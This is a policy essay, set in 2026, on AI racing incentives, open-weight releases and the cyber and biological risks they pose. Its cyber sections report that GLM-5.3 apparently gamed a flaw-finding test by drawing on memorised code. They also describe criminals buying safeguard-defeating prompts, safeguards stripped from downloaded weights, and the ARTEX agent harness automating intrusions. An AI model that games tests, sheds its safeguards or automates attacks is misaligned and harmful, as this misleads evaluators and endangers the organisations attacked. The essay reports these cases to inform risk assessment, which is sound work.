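How far labs slow down depends on V and four other quantities. N is the number of labs. The discount rate, r, measures how much value a lab loses when its rewards come a month later. The sensitivity of the contest, κ, measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds. π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain.

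1. **Racing labs.** Suppose one lab does enough extra research to arrive a month earlier. Its work accounts for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the total rises by V/N. The lab gets its rewards a month sooner, which is worth r, and improves its odds of the prize, which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N. It keeps speeding up until V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.
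2. **A common rule.** Suppose all the labs agree to do the same amount of research. If they all arrive a month earlier, the hazard rises by the whole of V. Each still gains r, but nobody's odds improve, because they have all moved together. The best rule for the labs as a group therefore sets V = r.
3. **Full and immediate publication.** Suppose every lab publishes each discovery about capabilities as soon as it makes it, so that all work from one shared frontier. A lab that does more research brings everyone's arrival forward and cannot improve its own odds. Bringing the shared frontier forward by a month costs the whole of V and gains r, so the labs again stop at V = r, without any agreement.

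In Gan's main example, V is higher when labs do more research. Labs that tolerate a higher V therefore move faster.

### What the numbers mean

Gan's example has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5. Racing labs would stop at about 8.3% a month, the sum of 3 × 0.25% (0.75%) and 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 (7.5%). That is 33 times the 0.25% at which they would stop under a common rule or full publication.

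| Situation | Labs stop at V of | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 8.3% a month | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate labs whose speed does not affect the prize | 0.75% a month | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, or full and immediate publication | 0.25% a month | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and chose the value of κ that produces that share. The calculation therefore shows how far labs racing this hard would slow down if the pressures on them disappeared, but it cannot show that real labs are racing this hard.

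The gap between racing labs and the common rule shrinks if AI is less dangerous. When Gan lowered the probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, racing labs stopped at 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's figure. The example fails if the takeoff at full speed takes less than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes the labs choose to spend half their computing power on research.

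Spending 0.06% on research would almost halt progress. The labs accept this because they lose only about 3% of their value for each year they wait. Gan leaves out what customers and patients lose in the meantime, and a government that counted those losses would choose a faster pace.

The result also depends on safety research progressing while capabilities stand still. Gan assumes that a year of safety research at the usual rate removes about 64% of the hazard at every later stage. If safety research made no progress during a delay, V would be negative, because the labs would only spend longer with dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow them. Supporters of racing raise a version of this objection when they say that safety researchers need more advanced models to study.

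### Real releases

Gan names three ways in which real publication falls short of the ideal, one of which is delay. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, so a lab that publishes three months late has odds of about 1.25 to 1 (e^(3 × 0.075)). Against two rivals who are level with each other, its chance of winning the prize is about 38%, compared with 33% if all three labs were level. A year's head start would make the odds 2.5 to 1 and the chance 55%.

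With these numbers, a short delay restores only a little of the contest, but that result depends on a modest κ. If customers committed to whichever lab arrived first, a three-month lead could decide the contest.

The research that labs keep private also gives them a reason to hurry. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that chooses how open to make its model before another company adapts it. A closed developer shares in the revenue, while a fully open one gets only indirect benefits such as reputation. As the original model improves, the developer increasingly prefers to keep it closed, because it can earn enough without anyone else's improvements. The leading labs therefore have the least reason to give up secrecy, even though their secrecy does the most to sustain a race.

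Even developers that publish weights withhold a lot. DeepSeek, for example, did not release R1's training data. Gan's ideal requires labs to share discoveries, but a lab that releases only weights shares the finished model without showing how it was made.

Finally, Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the calculation. If American labs published everything, Chinese labs could use American discoveries while keeping their own new ones secret. Today the situation is closer to the reverse. The Chinese lab Moonshot publishes its weights while Anthropic keeps its own private, so Anthropic can study Moonshot's models without giving up its lead.

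Gan's result covers only the case in which every lab publishes. When a trailing lab publishes alone, the leaders still compete with one another for the prize. They may feel more pressure, because their customers have a cheap alternative that is a few months behind.

### How more labs could undo the benefit

In the same model, adding labs makes each one hurry more, because each lab's work becomes a smaller part of the total hazard and there is one more rival to take business from. In the table, the number of labs changes while the size of the prize and κ stay the same.

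| Labs | Labs stop at V of | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% a month | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% a month | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% a month | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures assume that the industry's total hazard does not depend on the number of labs when each does the same amount of research. When Gan instead gave each lab a fixed hazard of its own, each lab's research could fall as others joined, but the total risk still rose in every case calculated, from one lab to five.

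It seems reasonable up to a point to infer that open models bring in more labs, though Gan does not say so. A start-up that downloads Kimi K3 can begin a few months behind the leaders, but it needs chips to stay that close, and Gan assumes every added lab has as much computing power as the others. Most companies that adapt open models never try to train a frontier model, so they would not count as labs in this sense.

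If open releases did bring in even one real competitor, incomplete openness could be worse than none. Publication that is late, partial and limited to some labs would do little to reduce the existing competition, and the new lab would push the others to move faster.

### An experiment on falling behind

The models assume that people respond to incentives as the equations describe. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed people playing a race game for money. They recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each to act as a company developing a technology. Their main analysis, published in July 2026, covers 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs.

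In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

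Each Unsafe choice increased the risk that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything, while losers faced no such risk. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half the maximum risk.

The rules gave players an incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 units each. If one chose Unsafe just once, that player would win and earn about 103 units on average, allowing for the setback risk, while the other would earn fewer than 9. If both always chose Unsafe, they would average about 27 units each.

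Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general willingness to gamble would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction.

They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis, if the rival had chosen it in the previous round.

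The finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, the pattern reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to choose it again. When Fernández Domingos and Han did not separate these situations, they found no clear effect of position.

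The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm what they found. Earlier choices also influence later ones in a repeated game, so we can't conclude from the figures that one player's move caused the next. The stakes were a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the winner, whereas the situation that matters most in Gan's model is a danger that all the labs share.

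The players also could not copy a rival's progress, so the experiment did not test openness. It does suggest a benefit of openness that Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out. In that model, a leader cuts safety when its lead is small, but in the experiment some players cut safety when they were behind. A company that can catch up by downloading a rival's work may feel less need to rush. Publication could therefore calm followers while making leaders more anxious.

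### Proposals to slow the frontier

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published proposals for pacing American AI development. Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company's work posed, and the government would set a limit on it. The group guessed that this would reduce the probability of catastrophe in its example from 75% to about 40%. In September, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The industry usually objects that a lab that slows down may lose its lead to a rival.

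Gan's figures support the objection. If one of the three labs cut its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%, compared with 6% if all three followed the rule. A promise by all three would not last without enforcement, since each would gain by secretly speeding up. If the common rule could delay the end of the takeoff by no more than 12 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 47%.

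Open releases make an agreed pause harder, because the agreement binds only the companies that join it. If the American labs stopped for a year and Moonshot kept up its pace, Moonshot would close the roughly three-month gap that Raschka measured and be ahead for the other nine months. Moonshot might slow down, since Chinese developers have probably learned from the American models they are chasing, but a paused lab could not count on that. Bostrom's point about a large group of rivals also applies, because the more companies can continue from published weights, the more likely it is that one of them will.

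Publication could help among companies that join an agreement. In Gan's model, members are tempted to cheat because a secret advance improves their odds. A rule requiring members to publish their discoveries would remove the advantage of any advance they revealed, but a cheat would keep its advance secret, so the rule would still need inspectors.

Companies could also share discoveries only with one another. Gan notes that limiting publication to American labs would require restricting foreign access. This might end the race between participating companies without helping rivals abroad. It would also leave a few large companies in charge of the most advanced research, which is what Mozilla and the Open Source Initiative most want to prevent. Sharing only safety methods, which Bostrom supports, avoids much of this conflict but would not end the race.

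### What the White House accord leaves out

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical threats.
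2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government does not appoint the auditor and that the companies did not agree on a common testing method.

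The accord does not limit how fast the companies may develop AI. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much as before by speeding up. Better safety work could still reduce the danger. In Gan's example, if every lab used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the labs did not respond to the lower danger by raising the share they use for research from 50% to 75%. With the same 25% for safety and a common rule on speed, the probability would be about 4%.

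Gan's model probably overstates that response because it ignores income from customers. Labs in the model can spend 25% on safety and 75% on research, which leaves nothing for customers. A real company would have to keep serving its customers, so audits might achieve more than Gan's figures suggest.

The accord also does little about open models. None of its four layers sets a condition for publishing weights, and a company's monitoring of a model ends when people download it. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of the leading open-weight models, did not sign. Even if the six companies kept every promise, developers outside the accord could keep publishing models a few months behind theirs.

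The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could in principle discuss speed at those meetings. Competition law is an obstacle because rivals who agree to hold back a product may look like a cartel. Gan argues that regulators should distinguish agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. But a common rule would also delay better products, and Gan's model doesn't include prices or customer demand, so it can't be used to estimate how much the delay would harm customers.

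## Whether open release helps attackers more than defenders

The labs in Gan's model endanger one another through their research. Most of the public argument about open weights instead concerns the danger that someone will download a finished model and use it to break into computers or make a disease. Banks, hospitals and vaccine makers can download the same model to defend against such attacks. Amodei and the signatories of the July letter disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more. There is far more evidence on computer security than on biology.

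### What a release adds

The marginal risk of releasing an open model is the danger it adds compared with what would have happened without the release. If a criminal already had something as good, the release adds no danger. The same comparison applies to the benefit for defenders, who may also have had other tools.

Suppose criminals break into 110 companies a year using an older open model, and some of them also get past the safeguards of a stronger closed one. A developer then publishes a model as strong as the closed one, and the criminals now break into 150 companies a year, so the release has added 40 break-ins. Someone who tested only the new model might blame it for all 150. Others might conclude that it added none because an equally strong closed model was already on sale.

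Companies may also use the new model to make repairs that they wouldn't have made with the closed one. If those repairs keep criminals out of 50 of the 150 companies, break-ins fall to 100 and the release has done more good than harm. If they protect only 15, break-ins fall to 135, which is still 25 more than without the release.

Each open model also adds to the tools criminals already have, so the next one looks less dangerous by comparison. Ten releases that each added 25 break-ins a year would together add 250 a year, the kind of accumulation Bengio and colleagues warned about.

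Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared it with earlier models on 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that was already available, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out about three months before Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 therefore gave attackers limited to open models roughly three months of progress.

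GLM-5.2 gave no extra skill to attackers who could already use Opus 4.6. It did cost less, at $6.12 for each task that both models solved every time, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and no provider could monitor its use. Many criminals had already found ways around such monitoring. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that they buy purpose-built malicious models, prompts that defeat safeguards, and stolen access keys. GLM-5.2 let them build their own versions of these tools and run them privately. Many of the AI-written attacks researchers had seen by then were poor, so a lack of skill probably held criminals back more than a lack of models.

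### How far open models trail in hacking

AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months in 2025. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps and about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 got as far as the closed model Opus 4.5 had. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would be harder to attack.

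Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. Since April, Anthropic had limited access to a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack as one of the main reasons. In September, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 could do much the same. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China stressed that this had taken only five months.

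The table compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5. An exploit is a working attack that takes advantage of a flaw. Z.ai's own results come from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, and Anthropic's come from Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026).

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
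|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in six hours) | Z.ai | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| ExploitBench (complete exploits) | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |

GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best closed models at finding flaws. It had also caught up with April's best at building exploits, but was well behind the June model. Anthropic and Z.ai evidently scored ExploitBench differently, so their two rows are not comparable.

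Estimates of the overall gap differ. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far and placed it about four months behind the American frontier, which included systems available only to vetted users. A month later, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months on its own index. CAISI and Epoch AI combined different sets of tests, while the chairmen's figure of five months covers one skill and one closed model. An attacker needs only the skills for a particular attack, so a model that lags by seven months on average may already be good enough for some attacks.

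Some of these results may overstate what the models can do in practice. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attack scenarios, and it completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. It drew on code it had memorised in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that has memorised the original code can spot an altered line more easily, but it would not have that advantage with a bank's private software. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the comparison between open and closed models may be more reliable than the scores themselves.

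Mythos Preview was not the only closed model with these skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks. When GLM-5.3 appeared, attackers who could get past a closed model's safeguards already had a possible source of similar help. How much GLM-5.3 added depends largely on how well those safeguards work, which benchmarks of skill do not measure.

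### What open models contributed to recent attacks

In late September and early October 2026, hackers stole customer records from at least seven South Korean financial firms, including three of the country's largest banks. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) reported that the thefts affected more than 67,000 people. Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a free Chinese-language program, on a server the attackers had apparently used. ARTEX is a harness, software that connects a language model to other tools. It gives the model a command line, divides the work of breaking in among several AI agents, and keeps a shared record of what they discover.

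CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker had run ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and the closed model Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Anthropic's coding tool, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026).

The models seem to have made the attacks faster. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, estimated that human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. But the attackers used ordinary methods. They probed weakly protected systems used by staff, contractors and loan agents, and probably tried passwords leaked from other services. They did not breach the banks' core systems. Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* reported that the authorities had not definitively established that AI carried out the attacks.

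The other large case began on 17 October, when a group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China started using ARTEX. Over 11 days it attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecommunications providers, and American semiconductor and defence organisations. CrowdStrike thought about 140 of the attacks had succeeded, though it had only moderate confidence about some of them, and confirmed that the attackers went on to operate inside nine of the organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports the company's estimate that a person can type up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

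Here, too, the model mostly helped a skilled person do more. An operator instructed the agents in Chinese, for example to find machines without CrowdStrike's software. Google's threat researchers have seen no evidence of hacking without a human in charge, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Vapor Panda ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek, along with a commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. ARTEX can also connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear whether either attacker downloaded DeepSeek's weights or paid for an online service. If they paid for a service, publishing the weights may have made little difference.

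Price better explains the choice of model. In one intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens. At the rates AISI estimated for its simulated attacks, those tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $1,200 with Claude Opus 4.5. Attacking 200 targets with the same token use for each would cost roughly $3,300 and $240,000, respectively. A government could pay either amount, but most lone criminals could not afford the larger one.

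Researchers at the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 found the same preference among hackers affiliated with the Chinese state, who more than doubled their attacks after handing routine tasks to AI. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that these groups like DeepSeek because it is cheap and has weak safeguards. TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving the stronger Kimi K3, and thinks the model costs hackers too much to run. Some groups used closed models. One used Anthropic's Claude Code to move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems, and a company that sells hacking tools consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a think tank.

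In the cases researchers have traced, hackers have mostly used cheap open models that were good enough, and the strongest open models have played a small part. A rule that covered only the strongest releases might have missed the models hackers chose.

CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month ended. Google first saw the new ARTEX harness in its cases in late August, about when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so ARTEX may explain the increase better than any new model. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate, as copies of a withdrawn model would.

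### What defenders gain

Models that find flaws can help people fix them. Z.ai worked with Chinese security teams and used its AI to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. This happened before Z.ai published the weights, so it is evidence that capable models help defenders, not that open release does. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders access to the closed model Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 flaws.

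Open release should matter most to defenders who cannot join such a programme or cannot send their data to anyone else. South Korean rules, for example, require banks to separate their internal networks from outside ones. After the thefts, regulators considered easing those rules so that banks could use AI for defence. A bank could run an open-weight model inside its own network and would depend less on such a change.

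The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that withholding a model does not contain its abilities. Its paper *Model Panic* describes how two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got results comparable to those of Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement by running several older open models in parallel on the same software. The Japanese developer Sakana AI reported matching Mythos and Fable with a similar system, which it designed to get around access restrictions.

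Vidoc's and Aisle's results are better evidence that open models can find flaws than that they can carry out attacks. Both firms worked on software in which Anthropic had already announced flaws, so they knew there was something to find. GLM-5.3's scores indicate that today's models find flaws more easily than they exploit them. If older open models could already do the work, a new open release adds less danger, but it also helps defenders less.

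Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees that restricting access can no longer keep these abilities from criminals. Uren believes this is also the view of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies warned organisations in June to prepare. But restrictions that delay access by a few months still have some value. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with the strongest closed models can find and repair flaws before everyone has similar tools.

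Z.ai gave defenders much less time than that. It delayed GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks to assess and strengthen the model's safeguards. A Concordia AI researcher quoted by Baptista and Chen in Reuters believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. When Z.ai announced the model, only 53 of the 2,436 flaws were public, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The company was still notifying the affected projects about the rest. Many of those projects probably had not finished fixing them by the time anyone could download the model and search for the same flaws.

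A security fix protects users only once they install it. Developers of open-source programs such as the Firefox browser often publish a fix in their code before they send out the update, and the fix shows where the flaw is. Epoch AI's researchers found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. If both sides find flaws faster but updates spread no faster, attackers gain.

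### Why biology is different

A software company can write a fix in a day and send it to every customer at almost no cost. Stopping a new disease takes much longer, because scientists have to identify the pathogen, design a vaccine, test it on people, manufacture it and deliver it. Better AI does little to speed up much of that work, which depends on clinics, factories and human bodies. The first COVID-19 vaccines became available about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and billions of people waited longer. Amodei fears that biology will favour attackers because defence is so much slower there than in software, and attackers also need to succeed only once.

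Someone who wants to make a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and a language model can supply only instructions. The 2025 reports from the National Academies and RAND both concluded that a biological weapon still required substantial expertise. Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack planned with an open model, so researchers have no incidents to study.

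Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI's progress in science has heightened concern about biological weapons. In 2025, several companies tested new models before launch and could not rule out that they would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. The report says governments face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof can leave people exposed. It recommends no particular policy.

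The companies' response to this uncertainty, adding safeguards, does not work for open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks. If closed models needed safeguards because nobody could rule out the danger, an open model of similar ability without safeguards poses the same possible danger with no protection against it.

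Marginal risk is also harder to judge when an event is rare and very large. Suppose a release raised the annual chance of a pandemic that killed ten million people by one in 10,000. That would add an expected 1,000 deaths a year, but no record of past incidents would reveal such a small change in probability. In computer security, by contrast, hundreds of attacks a month can show a trend.

### Removing safeguards and leaving out abilities

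Anthropic's tests showed how easily people who hold a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Its researchers altered GLM-5.3 and gave it three sets of harmful requests. On two of them, the refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2%, while the model's general scientific ability stayed broadly the same. Other developers published altered versions within days of the model's launch. The House chairmen put the cost of removing the safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. Z.ai had planned to reserve GLM-5.3's most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but the unaltered version it published refused none of the tasks in Irregular's tests.

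Some developers have therefore tried to leave dangerous abilities out of their models before release. One method is to filter certain material out of the training data. Altering the model later can undo its training to withhold answers, but does not supply knowledge the model never had. Someone would have to add that knowledge by training the model on the missing material or including the relevant documents in its input. Another method, modular training, aims to keep particular abilities in a part of the model that the developer can omit from the public version. The joint research by Anthropic and AE Studio that Amodei mentioned in July takes this approach.

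Chinese developers began reducing their models' hacking abilities after their government proposed export limits on such tools. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Tencent reduced these abilities in Hy4 before publishing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told them that removing material about attacks from the training data strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but is "not perfect". No one will know how well the reductions hold until skilled outsiders try to restore the abilities.

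They may not hold for hacking. Z.ai found that GLM-5.3's hacking skills emerged as the company scaled up the later stages of training, and that they improved faster than it had expected. The model's ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% on the same base model. A model that understands programs well already has much of what it needs to attack them, and a small amount of further training might supply the rest.

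Removing a model's hacking skills also makes it less useful to defenders, because finding a flaw and exploiting it require much of the same knowledge. The two skills are partly separable, since GLM-5.3 could match Mythos 5 at finding flaws but remained well behind at building exploits. Developers might be able to keep a model's ability to find flaws while limiting its ability to build exploits.

Filtering looks better suited to biology. Programmers, translators and most other users never need to know how to make pathogens more dangerous, so a developer can leave that knowledge out with little effect on them. Some vaccine researchers would lose a useful tool, but they could apply for supervised access to a closed model. A filtered model could still reason about documents, however, so an attacker who already had the right papers could ask it for help understanding them.

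### What would settle the question for computer security

So far, open models appear to have made attacks faster and cheaper without making new kinds of attack possible, and closed models could have done much of the same work. Any one release therefore seems to have added only modest harm. Cheap open models as a group have probably added more, because they let small teams attack hundreds of targets at once. GLM-5.3 might change this, since it can build complete exploits that earlier open models could not, but it played only a small part in the documented attacks. It is unclear whether defenders have gained as much, because most of the evidence on repairs comes from closed models.

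An experiment could measure how a release affects attackers and defenders together. Researchers would build many copies of one company's network, with alarms, staff on duty and updates that arrive as slowly as they do in real companies. Equally skilled teams would attack them. Some teams would have only the tools that existed before the release, including closed models with their safeguards in place, and others would also have the new open model. In each case, half of the defenders would have the new model too. If networks survived longer when both sides had it than when neither did, the release would favour defence. AISI's simulated networks could be a starting point, but they would need active defenders.

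Researchers could test the same question more cheaply with records from real networks. Security companies already know roughly how soon attackers begin exploiting a flaw after its fix is published, and software makers know how quickly users install updates. If, after a major open release, attacks begin sooner but users install updates no faster, attackers have gained. To tell whether publishing the weights mattered, researchers would also need to record which model an attacker used and whether it ran on the attacker's own machines.

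### What would settle the question for biology

Nobody has shown that open models make a biological attack more likely. Even so, the case for withholding a model is stronger in biology than in computer security, despite thinner evidence, because wrongly publishing one might contribute to a pandemic, while wrongly withholding one delays useful research. Nobody could withdraw a published model or send out a correction in time. This argument applies only to models that can substantially help with the difficult steps of an attack, and most open models probably cannot.

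The most useful test would be a randomized trial in which people without laboratory training use harmless microbes to complete tasks that need the same skills as dangerous work. One group would have the internet and closed models with safeguards, and the other would also have an open model without safeguards. The difference in how many people finished would measure how much the open model helps. The trial would need many participants, since a small one could miss an effect large enough to matter. It should also include trained biologists, who may gain more from a model than novices do because they can already carry out its instructions.

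A second test would show whether filtering works. Independent teams would receive a filtered model, a fixed budget and permission to restore the missing knowledge under secure conditions. If they failed, or spent as much as it would cost to train a comparable model from scratch, the developer could publish the model with some confidence. If they succeeded cheaply, releasing it would be nearly as risky as releasing an unfiltered model. The test would need repeating as training became cheaper, because a copy published today will still be available to attackers with much larger budgets in ten years.

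## How rivalry is changing what gets released

Developers also withhold weights for reasons unrelated to weapons or hacking. A company may want to stop competitors from selling its work, and a government may want to keep a model away from a rival country. A newly closed model therefore doesn't necessarily support Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prediction that racing developers would become secretive, because companies usually have several motives at once and choose which to announce.

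These motives should lead to different release decisions. A company worried about competitors would close its models when it leads or sells access to them, and open them when it trails or makes its money elsewhere. A government worried about a rival country would care where the recipients live. Developers worried about misuse would withhold models with dangerous abilities, regardless of who is ahead, and be willing to publish the rest.

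### OpenAI's retreat from publishing

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit that encouraged its researchers to publish, but its founders did not expect to publish everything forever. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, its research director, wrote to Elon Musk and Sam Altman that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He feared that publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous, with a lot of hardware, to build an unsafe system. OpenAI had nothing to sell yet, but it was competing for staff, and Sutskever wrote that openness would help with recruitment in the meantime. OpenAI published the email in 2024 during its dispute with Musk.

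In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. These decisions are consistent with a real concern for safety.

When OpenAI launched GPT-3 in June 2020, it had a profit-making arm and a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft. It offered the model only as a service and gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for research, few people could run so large a model, and a service let OpenAI cut off anyone who misused it. With GPT-4 in 2023, it also withheld the model's size and training methods, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Competition better explains why it withheld the size, because the parameter count could help a rival such as Google but would be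 of little use to a criminal.

Competition later pushed OpenAI back toward open releases. Eleven days after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August it published two open-weight models, gpt-oss. Its researchers had first trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the level OpenAI treats as high risk. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model, without releasing its weights.

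### Meta closes and reopens

In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that giving Llama away did not reduce Meta's revenue because selling access to models was not its business. A year later he was more cautious, warning that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing its weights. The model was the first from a laboratory that Meta had set up after paying $14.3 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI, according to The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026).

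Meta reversed course within months. On 10 August it released a family of small open models, Muse Glimmer, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* that Zuckerberg did this because he did not want a handful of companies to control powerful AI and wanted American open models to beat those of DeepSeek and Moonshot.

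Meta then released the weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two linked Apple desktop computers. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it received extra safety training and met the company's own thresholds for release. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that Meta's independent directors will decide the safety criteria for future releases.

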